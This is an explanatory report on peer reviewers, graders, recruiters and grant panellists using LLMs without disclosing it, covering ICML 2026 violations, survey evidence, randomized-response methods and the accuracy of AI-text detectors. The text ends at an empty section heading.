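# Undisclosed AI use by reviewers, graders, recruiters and grant panels, and why official safeguards miss it

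## The gatekeepers, the tools and what counts as undisclosed use

Journals, universities, employers and research funders leave many of their decisions to individual gatekeepers. These are the referees, lecturers, recruiters and grant panellists whose judgement decides other people's access to publication, grades, jobs or funding. Since late 2022 they have had easy access to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI that reads and writes text in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many gatekeepers now consult an LLM while they judge, and many of those don't disclose it. This report calls LLM use undisclosed when the institution or the person judged isn't told about it, and prohibited when it breaks a rule the gatekeeper was under. Use can be either one without the other. Most of the measurements come from peer review at machine-learning conferences, and there is much less evidence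 on grading, hiring and grants.

The clearest cases come from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in its field. A researcher agrees to review under the conference's conservative policy, which bans LLMs from reviewing. A permissive policy lets other reviewers use them to understand papers and polish reviews. The researcher uploads a confidential manuscript PDF to a chatbot, asks for a review and pastes the answer into the conference's form. ICML also uses that form to ask every reviewer to affirm full compliance with the LLM policy, so the researcher submits a false statement along with the review.

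In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) reported on behalf of the conference organizers that 506 reviewers had used an LLM after agreeing not to, and that the conference had rejected papers submitted by many of them. The organizers said they were not judging the quality of the reviews or anyone's intentions. A flag meant only that the reviewer had used an LLM at some point while composing the review.

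### How the four kinds of decision work

Peer review is the best documented of the four. In computer science, the big conferences publish full papers and often count for as much as journals do. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that at ICML 2026, 17,886 reviewers read the submissions and advised 1,728 area chairs, the senior reviewers who oversee a paper's reviews and recommend a decision. More senior chairs then settle the borderline cases. Reviewers had four weeks to summarize each paper, discuss its strengths and weaknesses, score its soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4, give an overall recommendation from 1 to 6, and rate their own confidence. At a journal, an editor takes the area chair's place, invites a few referees and passes their reports on to the author.

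Many ICML reviewers are required to serve. Under the reciprocal reviewing rule described by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, authors must nominate a qualified reviewer from among themselves for each submission, and anyone with four or more submissions must serve in some role, with a few exemptions. If a reviewer neglects the job, the organizers may reject the reviewer's own submission without completing its review, which is called desk rejection. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the penalty can apply to every paper that lists the reviewer as an author, so it can also affect co-authors who did nothing wrong.

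Grading involves fewer people. A lecturer or teaching assistant reads the work, usually against a marking scheme, and returns a mark with some comments. At some universities a second marker checks a sample. In hiring, a recruiter or manager shortlists applicants, often using software the employer has bought, and then interviews those on the shortlist. Applicants who aren't shortlisted often get a form letter.

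Grant review works much like journal peer review, but adds a panel meeting. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the law requires at least three reviewers for each application. They write critiques and give scores, and the agency keeps their assignments confidential, as NIH staff explained in a 2023 talk. The panel then meets in a closed session and produces a summary statement that combines the assigned reviewers' comments with the committee's view, according to NIH's *Peer Review Process*. Directors of the agency's institutes make the final funding decisions, the University of Arizona tells its applicants. Roughly the bottom half of applications were not discussed unless a reviewer asked, according to *First-Level Peer Review*, a 2019 guide from NIAID, the NIH institute for allergy and infectious diseases. The outcome of those applications depended on the assigned reviewers' written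 assessments alone, and the applicants received the critiques with no account of any discussion.

In every setting, the person being judged sees only the finished review, mark, critique or letter. Area chairs, editors and panel officers see the same text somewhat earlier, along with any discussion that follows. Nobody sees the evaluator reading, taking notes or using another browser tab. ICML is more open than most because it publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but those also show only the finished text.

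### From polishing to handing over the judgement

A gatekeeper can use an LLM for anything from correcting punctuation to making the judgment itself. The mildest use is polishing, in which an LLM improves the wording of text a person has already written without adding content. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) built a collection of reviews that illustrates both polishing and heavier uses. They started with reviews that people wrote in 2017 or earlier, before chatbots could have helped, and had LLMs polish them for grammar, flow and clarity. For a more heavily assisted version, they gave the LLM the paper and a list of key points from a human review, and told it to elaborate. Finally, they produced reviews that contained no human opinion. Some came from a prompt with only the paper and the conference's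 guidelines, while others came from a prompt that added general reviewing advice of the kind a reviewer trying to save effort might find online.

Reviews that an LLM expanded from a reviewer's key points are hard to classify. On average, 163 words of points became 679 words of review. A person chose what to criticize, but most of the wording, and presumably some of the supporting argument, came from the model. Saha and colleagues called such reviews "mixed" and counted them as violations of a polishing-only rule. They also found that an LLM polishing a draft may add new content if the reviewer uploads the paper too, or forgets to tell the model to leave the content alone.

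Some AI use falls between help with wording and help with the verdict, such as explaining a concept, finding related work or checking a proof. ICML's organizers had trouble drawing a boundary here. Under the permissive policy described in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025), reviewers could use an LLM to help them understand a paper but not to summarize it, because summarizing went against the aim of keeping human assessment central. A reviewer who asks what section 3 means and gets three paragraphs back may struggle to say whether the LLM has explained the section or summarized it. Grading and hiring involve a similar range of uses. A lecturer can ask for kinder phrasing of some feedback or for a mark, and a recruiter can ask what a job title means or which ten applicants to interview.

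Who supplies the tool also matters. An official tool is an AI system that the institution has chosen, tested and deployed. Shadow use is undisclosed use through a tool the institution neither supplies nor monitors, such as a personal chatbot account. In Kim and colleagues' survey of ICML reviewers, ChatGPT accounted for 53.1% of the tools that LLM users named, Claude for 22.6% and Gemini for 15.3%. Of the mentions that specified an account type, only 16.2% were of enterprise or university licences.

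### Disclosure, permission and judgement

Arguments about gatekeepers' AI use tend to conflate whether they disclosed it, whether the rules permitted it, and whether it replaced their own judgement.

A referee might read a manuscript closely, write a report and have a chatbot smooth the English without disclosing it. The judgement is still entirely the referee's, and whether the use is prohibited depends on the publisher. Elsevier forbids referees to upload even their own reports, since a report may contain confidential information, while Taylor & Francis allows LLMs for improving the language. (*Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, presents both rules.) At the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the offence would be the failure to disclose, because reviewers must report any use of an LLM.

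Suppose a referee reads nothing, has a chatbot write the whole report, and says so in the first line. The referee has disclosed everything but exercised no judgement, and it is unclear whether ICLR's rules permit this. Kim and colleagues class ICLR 2026 among the venues that do not explicitly prohibit particular forms of assistance and rely instead on disclosure and accountability. Saha and colleagues class the same conference among those that allow only polishing. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University is an author of both papers. An ordinary reviewer could understandably be confused when people who study these rules closely classify them differently.

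The moral objection to delegating a review concerns both judgement and disclosure. An editor asks a particular person for a review. Daily Nous argues that a referee who quietly passed the manuscript to a colleague or graduate student and signed the result would be submitting someone else's work, and that using a chatbot instead is still fraud. One commenter replied that referees ought to use the most reliable permitted means of finding errors, which in some cases includes an LLM. Another, Brian Weatherson, answered that good individual uses do not add up to a good policy. A careful double check might improve some reviews, but general permission could lower the average if too many people slid from checking to delegating. Which effect is larger is an empirical question that the comment thread cannot settle.

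Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, asked 109 computer scientists how necessary it was to disclose AI use in 21 research tasks, with more or less human involvement. Respondents considered disclosure more necessary when the human contributed less. But in 13,867 disclosure statements from two conferences, authors most often reported using AI to polish text and edit code, where respondents thought disclosure mattered less. The study dealt with authors and deliberately left out peer-review tasks. If reviewers behave similarly, and they may not, their disclosures will mostly cover uses where disclosure seems less necessary.

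### Why these roles attract it

Workload is the obvious reason. ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, an increase of 277%. Su and Su, writing on the organizers' behalf in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, acknowledged that the supply of good reviewers has grown much more slowly. For 2026, ICML aimed to assign each reviewer five or six papers and granted no reduced loads. ICLR's reviewers had two weeks to review five papers, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), which relays a report in *Nature*. Mao (2026), who oversaw reviewers as an area chair, described in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* an allotment of 16 papers that took up time on working days and weekends.

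Other fields feel some of the same pressure. Submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* rose by 42%, a figure that Dase, Colin-Arce and colleagues, in *AI in Peer Review*, cite in a survey of the debate. Among 120 researchers in empirical software engineering, Bogner and Verdecchia (2026), in *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering*, estimated an average of 25 to 32 reviews a year each, and 110 of the 120 named workload as an obstacle to reviewing well. (Most of these respondents were established academics in Europe and North America, and people who answer a survey about reviewing probably care about it more than most.)

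Much of this work is unpaid, and philosophers commenting at Daily Nous disagreed about whether that excuses anything. One called refereeing uncompensated labour that overworked academics have almost no incentive to do properly. Another said it is part of the job their salaries already cover, and a third advised anyone short of time to say no. ICML's reciprocal reviewers cannot easily do that. Lecturers and recruiters, by contrast, are paid a salary to judge, though usually alongside other duties.

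Confidentiality rules forbid reviewers to upload submissions to AI tools, but probably also make them more tempted to do it. Most publishers bar referees from putting manuscripts into these tools out of concern for confidentiality, as Dase and colleagues note. The same concern keeps reviewers from asking a colleague for help, which is the traditional remedy. ICML, for example, forbids them to discuss or share a submission with anyone unless the program chairs approve. A reviewer stuck on a proof can instead ask a chatbot without telling any colleague or editor.

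AI use is also hard to detect from what gatekeepers produce, which is prose and a few numbers. LLMs produce fluent prose more easily than anything else, and a thin or eccentric review doesn't reveal AI use, because people write plenty of those unaided. In Bogner and Verdecchia's survey, 82 of 120 respondents complained that other reviewers' reports were shallow or very short. In a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, two committees judged the same papers independently and disagreed on 23% of them; about half the list of accepted papers would have changed on a rerun. Because human reviewers disagree that much, an area chair can't infer much from a surprising verdict.

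### Why every count is partial

People hide things that are embarrassing as well as things that are forbidden. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas asked 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. About 60% said they used AI themselves, but they put their peers' use at about 90%, according to University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use*. Both answers describe the same population, so they should roughly agree. When the researchers asked other students to explain the gap, most pointed to shame and fear of looking incompetent. Some of the gap may instead come from students overestimating their peers' use, so 90% can't be taken as the true rate. Still, students were apparently reluctant to admit to a common habit even though they had signed no reviewing agreement, and a reviewer who has signed one has more to lose.

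Surveys of gatekeepers share this problem and sometimes add to it. Kim and colleagues' ICML survey excluded the reviewers the conference had already caught, between 1% and 2% of the total. Methods that do not depend on honesty also miss cases. An AI-text detector, software that estimates from wording alone whether an LLM wrote a text, cannot show whose opinion the words express. It also has a false positive rate, the share of innocent cases it wrongly flags. A hidden marker is an instruction placed in a document, unseen by human readers, that makes an LLM include telltale phrases in its output. It catches people who upload the marked file and leave the phrases in. A reviewer who asks a chatbot whether a paper is any good and rewrites the answer in their own words will usually escape both the marker and the detector, and a survey will count them only if they admit it.

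## What reviewers and employees admit in surveys

In surveys, between 2% and 53% of peer reviewers have reported using AI. These figures are compatible, because the 2% are reviewers who had an AI tool write a whole review, while the 53% includes anyone who has had any help from one.

The 53% comes from a survey of 1,645 active researchers worldwide, which Frontiers, a large open-access publisher, ran in May and June 2025. Its white paper, *Unlocking AI's untapped potential* (2025), gives the question as "How often do you use AI tools when peer reviewing articles?" and adds that regular use "remains limited". The 53% therefore seems to include everyone who gave an answer other than never.

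NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026), a notice from an American standards body for publishers and libraries, misreports another figure from this survey. It gives 24% as the share of reviewers who had used AI for peer review in 2024, which would mean that use more than doubled in a year. In the white paper, 24% is the share of reviewers who had increased their own use over the past year. That group can include people who were already using AI, and it leaves out anyone whose use held steady, so the figure can't serve as a baseline for 2024.

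According to Frontiers' advice article for early-career reviewers, 87% of early-career researchers use AI tools in their work generally. The figure for reviewing is 61% among reviewers with up to five years' experience, against 45% among those with 15 years or more. A NextShark news story, *Half of peer reviewers now use AI*, wrongly gives 87% as the share of early-career researchers who use AI to evaluate manuscripts. Frontiers' press release, *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025), may have started the mix-up, since it mentions "87% adoption" without specifying what was adopted. The advice article also says the 61% use AI "regularly", which is hard to square with the white paper. The overall figure of 53% counts any use, and since 61% and 45% lie on either side of it, they probably do too.

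AI use varies more by region than by career stage. NISO lists 77% for China, 65% for Africa, 46% for Europe and 31% for North America. The worldwide figure depends heavily on how many respondents came from each place, so an editor whose referees are mostly American shouldn't assume half of them use AI.

Frontiers' categories also make it hard to tell permitted help from prohibited help. The advice article lists "drafting or polishing review reports" as one item, although many venues allow polishing and forbid drafting. NISO gives a figure of 59% for report writing, presumably a share of AI users, since it exceeds the 53% who use AI at all. Only about 19% used AI to examine methods, statistics or the logic of an argument.

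Frontiers has a position on how publishers should handle reviewers' AI use. In *Now Is the Time for AI in Peer Review*, its director of research integrity, Vicario (2026), argues that blanket restrictions push this use "under the radar" and asks for disclosure rules that don't penalize responsible use. A high count supports that argument, though that isn't evidence that Frontiers inflated the number. Still, "most peer reviewers now use AI" is a stronger headline than "most have tried it", the advice article's wording for the same 53%.

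### How the wording moves the number

IOP Publishing, which publishes physics journals, does not allow AI in peer review. In August 2025 it invited 30,570 people who had recently reviewed or co-authored for its journals to take a survey, and 348 replied. *AI and Peer Review 2025* (IOP Publishing, 2025) reports that 113 of the respondents, or 32%, said they had "ever used any AI tools" to support their reviewing. The publisher then asked those 113 how they had used AI and let them choose more than one answer.

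| What the respondent had done with an AI tool | Respondents | Share of all 348 |
|---|---|---|
| Any use to support peer review | 113 | 32% |
| Improved the flow and grammar of a finished review | 73 | 21% |
| Digested or summarized the article | 46 | 13% |
| Translated a review into English | 30 | 9% |
| Turned a simple review or bullet points into a longer one | 15 | 4% |
| Had the tool create a review from the full article | 6 | 2% |
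| Had the tool create a review from part of the article | 6 | 2% |

The 2% for AI-written reviews is therefore six people. If nobody ticked both of the last two rows, 12 people (3%) had a tool create a review for them. Fifteen people had a tool expand bullet points, which Saha and colleagues count as breaking a polishing-only rule. Including them brings the total to between 15 and 27 people (4% to 8%), depending on how far the groups overlap.

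Feetham-Walker (2025), in *How is AI used in peer review?*, presents these results for IOP and slightly overstates two of them. She describes the 13% as uploading entire manuscripts, but the option mentioned only digesting or summarizing an article, which a reviewer could do with a pasted section. She also says that 21% used AI "purely" for flow and grammar, but more than half of the users ticked several boxes, so some of the 73 who chose that option probably used AI for other things as well.

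The word "ever" in IOP's question matters as much as the kind of help. Suppose 100 reviewers each write 25 reviews a year, and 32 of them have used AI. If each of the 32 tried it once that year, they used it in 1.3% of the 2,500 reviews, and if they used it every time, the share was 32%. The answer to IOP's question would be 32% in both cases. An editor who wants to know about the reviews now coming in needs a question about a particular round of reviewing. Kim and colleagues put such a question to ICML's 2026 reviewers, and 22.5% of those under the no-LLM policy reported using an LLM anyway.

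Bogner and Verdecchia asked 120 software-engineering reviewers how they used LLMs when reviewing. Seventy said they didn't, and the other 50 (42%) did. Most of the use was mild. Thirty-nine reviewers used LLMs to improve the presentation of their reviews, and 22 to make them more polite or respectful. Eleven had an LLM summarize the paper, four had it list the key issues, and one had it write a full draft to refine by hand. Only six reviewers ran a model locally, so at least five of the 11 reviewers who got summaries must have used an online service.

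Respondents also disagree about what counts as AI. Some respondents to IOP's survey named Turnitin, best known as a plagiarism checker, among their tools, and a few in Bogner and Verdecchia's survey named Grammarly or the translation service DeepL. A reviewer who has used only a grammar checker could honestly answer either yes or no to a question about "any AI tools".

All this makes comparisons over time unreliable. IOP Publishing notes that its 32% is well above the 12% who told the publisher Wiley in 2024 that they used AI to help with reviewing, and suggests that physical scientists may be unusual or that use has grown. Use has probably grown, given how fast people took up chatbots in those years, but the gap between the two results doesn't measure that growth, because the publishers asked different people different questions.

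### Reviewers when they are the authors

IOP also asked respondents whether they would be unhappy if a reviewer used AI to write a report on a paper they had co-authored. Of the 345 who answered, 195 (57%) said they would be, and 19% disagreed. Fewer (42%) said they would be unhappy if the reviewer used AI to augment the report.

The published percentages don't establish the contradiction Feetham-Walker describes, that a third of researchers use AI as reviewers yet most of "those same researchers" would object to it as authors. The 32% who had used AI and the 57% who would object add up to 89%, so every objector could be someone who has never used AI in a review. Even the six people who had a tool review a full article may all have been willing to have their own papers reviewed that way. To show a contradiction, IOP would have to report how the 113 users answered the question about their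 own papers.

Authors care a lot about what kind of help reviewers get from AI. They objected most strongly to AI writing the report, while most of the AI use that IOP's reviewers admitted was polishing, translating and summarizing.

### Breaking workplace rules

The largest survey on concealed AI use covers employees in general. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The University of Melbourne team had funding from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG and used online panels that matched most countries' adult populations by age, gender and region. The workplace findings come from a smaller group of more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. The findings on misuse exclude the 27% of employees who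 never use AI at work.

Almost half of the employees who used AI said they had used it in ways that broke their employer's policies. About as many said they had put company information, such as sales or customer data, into a public AI tool. And 57% said they had avoided revealing their AI use or had presented AI-generated content as their own.

These percentages include people who answered "rarely". Without them, the figures for the two questions about concealment fall from 55% and 61% to 39% and 42%. The percentages are also lower when measured against all employees instead of only those who use AI. If 57% of AI users have concealed their use and 73% of employees use AI, then about 42% of all employees have concealed it.

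Gillespie and colleagues also compared workplaces with different rules. Among AI users whose employer had banned generative AI, 67% reported breaking policy, against 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. The researchers suggest that outright bans may be ineffective, but the comparison is weaker evidence for that than it looks. It excludes employees who obey a ban by not using AI, so those it counts under a ban are disproportionately people who ignore it. If a firm with 100 employees banned AI, 70 stopped using it, and 20 of the other 30 admitted breaking the rules, the firm's rate would be 67% even though most of its staff had obeyed the ban. Employees with no AI policy also have fewer rules to break, which could help explain their lower rate.

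Gillespie and colleagues found that large numbers of people, across many countries and trades, hide their AI use from those they work for, which suggests that concealment by gatekeepers is not unusual. They also found that 56% of AI users have used it at work without knowing whether they were allowed to, so some prohibited use by referees and recruiters is probably due to confusion about the rules. After adjusting for how often people used AI, the study found no difference between industries in inappropriate or complacent use, so there is no obvious reason to expect universities to be an exception. Among employees who use AI at work, 70% use free public tools and 42% use tools their employer provides (many use both), which is consistent with the shadow use among ICML's reviewers.

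The employee survey can't be used to estimate how many reviewers, graders, recruiters or grant panelists hide their AI use. Its questions covered all kinds of work, and hiding a chatbot's help with a slide presentation is different from letting it make a decision about another person's career. Most referees also don't work for the journal whose rules they might break, and they risk different penalties from employees.

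### Who answers, and how honestly

Gillespie and colleagues warn that their figures may understate misuse even though the survey was anonymous. Bogner and Verdecchia think that LLM use in their field is probably more frequent and more questionable than their 120 respondents reported. Of those respondents, 81 favoured banning authors and reviewers who use LLMs unethically, so anyone who had done so could expect many colleagues to disapprove. IOP's respondents were in an even more awkward position, because IOP forbids AI in peer review and was asking its own recent reviewers and authors whether they had used it.

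What respondents report about other people hints at the size of the problem. In the Melbourne study, 47% of AI users said they had used AI at work in ways that others could consider inappropriate, but 63% had seen or heard of other people doing so. Only one of Bogner and Verdecchia's reviewers admitted having an LLM draft a whole review, yet 20 named AI-generated reviews as a frequent fault in other people's. Neither gap measures concealment directly. Several colleagues can notice the same offender, and reviewers may be wrong about which reports an AI wrote. (In IOP's survey 42% believed they could identify one accurately; nobody tested them.)

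Surveys can also overstate use, because people who care about AI are more likely to answer questions about it. IOP Publishing reports that only 1.1% of the people it invited replied, and strong opinions may have prompted some of them to do so. In its 2024 survey, which covered peer review generally and had 3,046 respondents, 36% were neutral about AI's effect on reviewing, compared with 22% in its 2025 survey, which was entirely about AI. IOP interprets this as opinion becoming more polarized, but cautions that the samples differ. The neutral share would also fall if neutral people were less likely to answer a survey about AI.

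With so few replies, a small difference in willingness to respond can greatly change the estimate. If AI users were twice as likely to reply as non-users, IOP's 32% would imply a true rate of about 19%. If they were half as likely, the true rate would be about 49%. Both rates fall outside the usual margin of error for a sample of 348, which is about five percentage points either way.

### Asking without learning anyone's secret

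Survey researchers have a way to reduce the fear, though it doesn't help with who replies. In randomized response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, each person's answer depends partly on chance, so a yes from any individual proves nothing, but the organizers can still work out the rate for the group. One common version would run as follows at a conference:

1. The organizers ask each reviewer, "Did you use an LLM to write any part of your reviews this year?"
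2. The reviewer rolls a die where nobody else can see it.
3. A reviewer who rolls a 1 answers yes, whatever the truth. One who rolls a 6 answers no, whatever the truth. Anyone who rolls a 2, 3, 4 or 5 answers honestly.
4. The organizers collect the answer and never learn the roll.

Suppose 1,200 reviewers take part and 400 say yes. About 200 will have rolled a 1 and said yes automatically, and another 200 will have rolled a 6 and said no. The other 800 answered honestly, and they gave the remaining 200 yeses. The estimated rate of use is 200 out of 800, or 25%.

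In general, if Y is the share of all respondents who say yes and U is the share who really used an LLM, then

Y = 1/6 + (4/6) × U

and therefore

U = (Y − 1/6) ÷ (4/6).

In the example, Y is 1/3, so U is (1/3 − 1/6) ÷ (4/6) = 1/4. About 150 of the 400 people who said yes had not used an LLM, which protects the other 250.

The protection makes the estimate less precise. With 1,200 respondents, the estimate of 25% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, compared with 2.5 points if everyone had answered a direct question honestly. The method would need about 3,200 respondents to match that 2.5-point margin. It would have been useless for the rarest category in IOP's survey, which had 348 respondents, because a true rate of 2% would have had a margin of about 6 points.

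The method also depends on people following the instructions, and an innocent reviewer may dislike saying yes just because a die came up 1. If half of the 200 people who rolled a 1 refused, the organizers would count 300 yeses and estimate 12.5%, half the true figure. In an online survey, respondents may not trust a die on the organizers' website, so it is better if they roll a real one at home.

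A list experiment hides individual answers without a die roll. The organizers randomly split reviewers into two groups. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I submitted a review late", and the second sees the same four plus "I had an LLM write part of a review". Reviewers report only how many of the statements are true of them. If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.1, the extra statement is true of about 20% of reviewers. This method is easier to follow than the die roll, but it also needs large samples and doesn't protect anyone for whom all five statements are true.

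Frontiers, IOP Publishing, Bogner and Verdecchia, and Gillespie and colleagues all asked their questions directly, so their results can't show how many people kept quiet out of fear.

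## What text detectors find in peer reviews, and how often they are wrong

AI-text detectors need only the text of reviews, so they work even when reviewers don't admit to using LLMs. ICLR and some other conferences publish thousands of reviews every year. Researchers have used detectors both to estimate how much of a collection of reviews came from LLMs and to classify individual reviews. Estimating the share is easier because it doesn't require identifying which reviews contain LLM text.

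### Estimating a share without judging any single review

Some adjectives suddenly became common in peer reviews after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, found that a sentence in an ICLR 2024 review was 9.8 times as likely as before to contain "commendable", 11.2 times as likely to contain "intricate" and 34.7 times as likely to contain "meticulous". Given enough sentences, the combined frequencies of many such words give a good estimate of how much LLM text is in a collection of reviews. But none of these words proves that a particular reviewer used an LLM, since people used them all before 2022.

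Liang and colleagues treated the sentences in a collection as a mixture:

observed text = (1 − α) × P + α × Q

Here P is the pattern of word use in human reviews, Q is the pattern in LLM reviews, and α is the fraction of the text that came from an LLM. The researchers estimated P from ICLR reviews written for the 2018 to 2022 conferences. For Q, they had an LLM write reviews using the papers and the conference's reviewing instructions. They left out technical terms and counted only adjectives, which gave steadier results than verbs, nouns or adverbs.

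For each adjective, they worked out what share of human sentences and what share of LLM sentences contained it. The probability of a sentence x under P is the product of the human shares for the adjectives it contains, multiplied by one minus the share for every adjective it lacks. Q(x) works the same way with the LLM shares. Finally, they chose the α that makes the observed sentences most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. That means finding the highest value of

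L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)]

where the sum runs over all the sentences.

An invented example with a single adjective shows how this works. Suppose the word occurs in 1% of human sentences and 21% of LLM sentences, and that 30 of a conference's 1,000 sentences contain it. If a fraction α of the sentences came from an LLM, the word should occur in a share 0.01 + 0.20α of them, so

L(α) = 30 × log(0.01 + 0.20α) + 970 × log(0.99 − 0.20α).

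With natural logarithms, L is −137.0 at α = 0.05, −134.7 at α = 0.10 and −139.6 at α = 0.20. L peaks at exactly α = 0.10, where the expected number of sentences with the word is 30. With hundreds of adjectives, no single α fits every count, so the formula gives the α that fits them best overall.

In this example, an LLM wrote 100 sentences and people wrote 900. The telltale word appears in 21 of the LLM's sentences and nine of the human ones. Anyone who used the word to accuse reviewers would be wrong about nine of those 30 sentences and would miss the other 79 that the LLM wrote. The estimate that an LLM wrote 10% of the whole collection is still correct.

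Liang and colleagues tested the method on reviews from before ChatGPT, mixed with LLM reviews in known proportions of up to 25%. The estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true share. At real conferences, the estimate rose after ChatGPT's release from 1.6% to 10.6% at ICLR, from 1.9% to 9.1% at NeurIPS, and from 2.4% to 6.5% at CoRL, a robotics conference. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, had the highest estimate in 2023, at 16.9%, but no earlier reviews to compare. There was no significant rise at 15 Nature Portfolio journals. The true share before ChatGPT must have been close to zero, so one or two points of each later estimate are probably error.

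The published range of 6.5% to 16.9% is a share of text. An α of 10% could mean that a tenth of reviewers had ChatGPT write everything, or that all of them had it write a tenth of each review. Liang and colleagues doubted that many reviewers were generating whole reviews. In their tests, the estimate barely changed when ChatGPT corrected only typos and grammar in human reviews. When it expanded a bare outline into a full review, the method counted nearly all of the result as LLM text. The range therefore leaves out most polishing but includes reviews in which a person chose the criticisms and ChatGPT wrote them up.

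Estimated AI use was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, in reviews where the reviewer reported low confidence, and among reviewers who replied less to the papers' authors. It was lower in reviews that contained "et al.", a rough sign that the reviewer had cited other work. These patterns are consistent with hurried reviewers turning to ChatGPT, but Liang and colleagues caution that they can't establish causes.

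These results are now mainly of historical interest, and repeating the analysis with the same adjectives would probably underestimate LLM use. Gray (2025) reports in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* that after several studies publicized telltale words in spring 2024, authors of research papers abruptly stopped using some of the best-known ones, while less famous markers kept spreading. Most reviewers at these conferences are also authors and presumably read the same news. Newer LLMs may also favour different words, so researchers would have to estimate Q again for each generation of models.

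### Classifying reviews one at a time

Researchers can use a classifier to label each review and then count the labels. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, did this for ICLR and the journal *Nature Communications* as part of a course at the University of Pennsylvania. They took real reviews from 2021 and generated an equal number of synthetic ones with one LLM, DeepSeek Reasoner, and one prompt. For each venue, they trained a separate classifier to tell the two kinds apart, using Longformer, a language model built for long documents. They then applied each classifier unchanged to samples from later years.

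| Year | ICLR reviews classified as AI-generated | *Nature Communications* reviews classified as AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 of 1,937 (0.1%) | 0 of 348 (0%) |
| 2023 | 0 of 1,887 (0%) | 1 of 287 (0.3%) |
| 2024 | 133 of 1,818 (7.3%) | 8 of 460 (1.7%) |
| 2025 | 392 of 1,961 (20.0%) | 50 of 406 (12.3%) |

The first two ICLR rows are the best evidence that the classifier works. Reviewers for those conferences wrote before ChatGPT's release, and the classifier flagged only two of their 3,824 reviews. It evidently doesn't often mistake unaided human writing for AI, at least in reviews from around the time of its training data. (Shen and Wang also report a perfect score on the 2021 reviews, but those were the training set, so the score means little.)

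The 20% for 2025 is much less certain. Shen and Wang acknowledge that they don't know how well a classifier trained on DeepSeek's reviews recognizes those from ChatGPT or Gemini. Saha and colleagues found that unfamiliar LLMs can cause errors in either direction when they trained their own classifier and held back one LLM's reviews at a time. With a Llama model held back, the classifier missed 8% to 14% of the reviews that Llama had mostly written. With a Qwen model held back, it caught every review that Qwen had mostly written but also flagged 11.5% of the human reviews that Qwen had only polished.

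Shen and Wang think their percentages probably understate AI-assisted reviewing, because many reviewers use an LLM only to polish their writing. That is reasonable if the classifier doesn't flag polished reviews. But they didn't test it on polished reviews, so some of the 392 reviews it flagged may have been written by people and only polished by an LLM.

The journal's figures also come from small samples, so the 12.3% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way from sampling alone. Shen and Wang report that growth at *Nature Communications* was steepest between the third and fourth quarters of 2024, and suggest that free access to a better ChatGPT model may partly explain it. However, the classifier flagged only eight reviews in all of 2024, too few to show which quarter had the steepest growth. The increase from 2024 to 2025 is far too large to be sampling error. It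 also doesn't conflict with the flat result that Liang and colleagues got for Nature's journals, since they looked at earlier reviews.

### Pangram's 21%

The best-known figure comes from Pangram Labs, a company that sells an AI-text detector. The researcher Graham Neubig had offered a bounty for an analysis of ICLR 2026, and Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, published the company's answer. Pangram used a model called EditLens, which sorts text into five categories: fully human-written, lightly, moderately or heavily AI-edited, and fully AI-generated. It put 15,899 reviews, or 21%, in the last category and found some AI involvement in more than half. (Emi gives the total as 70,000 reviews, but 15,899 is 21% of about 75,700.)

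Shen and Wang's 20% is for ICLR 2025 and Pangram's similar figure is for the following year, so the match doesn't show that the two detectors agree. If reviewers' use of LLMs grew in between, the detectors would probably produce different rates on the same reviews.

Emi also checked EditLens on all the ICLR reviews from 2022. It labelled about one in 1,000 as lightly edited, one in 5,000 as moderately edited, one in 10,000 as heavily edited and none as fully AI-generated. Pangram has a commercial interest in reporting such low error rates, and Emi's post ends by urging conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection, but outside tests have also found that Pangram rarely flags unaided human text. A more important limitation is that the check can't show how EditLens treats polished reviews, because no reviewer in 2022 could have polished one with ChatGPT.

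Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, checked Pangram's labels against authors' complaints. They searched 159,775 author comments at ICLR 2026 and found 58 cases in which authors accused a particular review of being AI-generated. Pangram had labelled 50 of those reviews as fully AI-generated and only two as fully human. Many of the complaints about these 50 cited concrete evidence, such as references to papers that don't exist, and in one case the reviewer admitted using ChatGPT. In the other eight cases, authors offered only vague suspicions.

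That is encouraging for Pangram, but authors complain about the most blatant cases, which are also the easiest to detect. The two judgements also may not be fully independent, because Pangram posted its ICLR results online and some authors could have looked up a review before complaining about it.

Emi found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores. He argues that reviewers must therefore be using AI to judge papers and not just to reword their reviews, because rewording alone would leave the average score unchanged. This doesn't follow, because reviewers who are short of time might be both more lenient and more likely to use an LLM. The scores would then differ even if every reviewer chose their own score.

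### What happens to polished reviews

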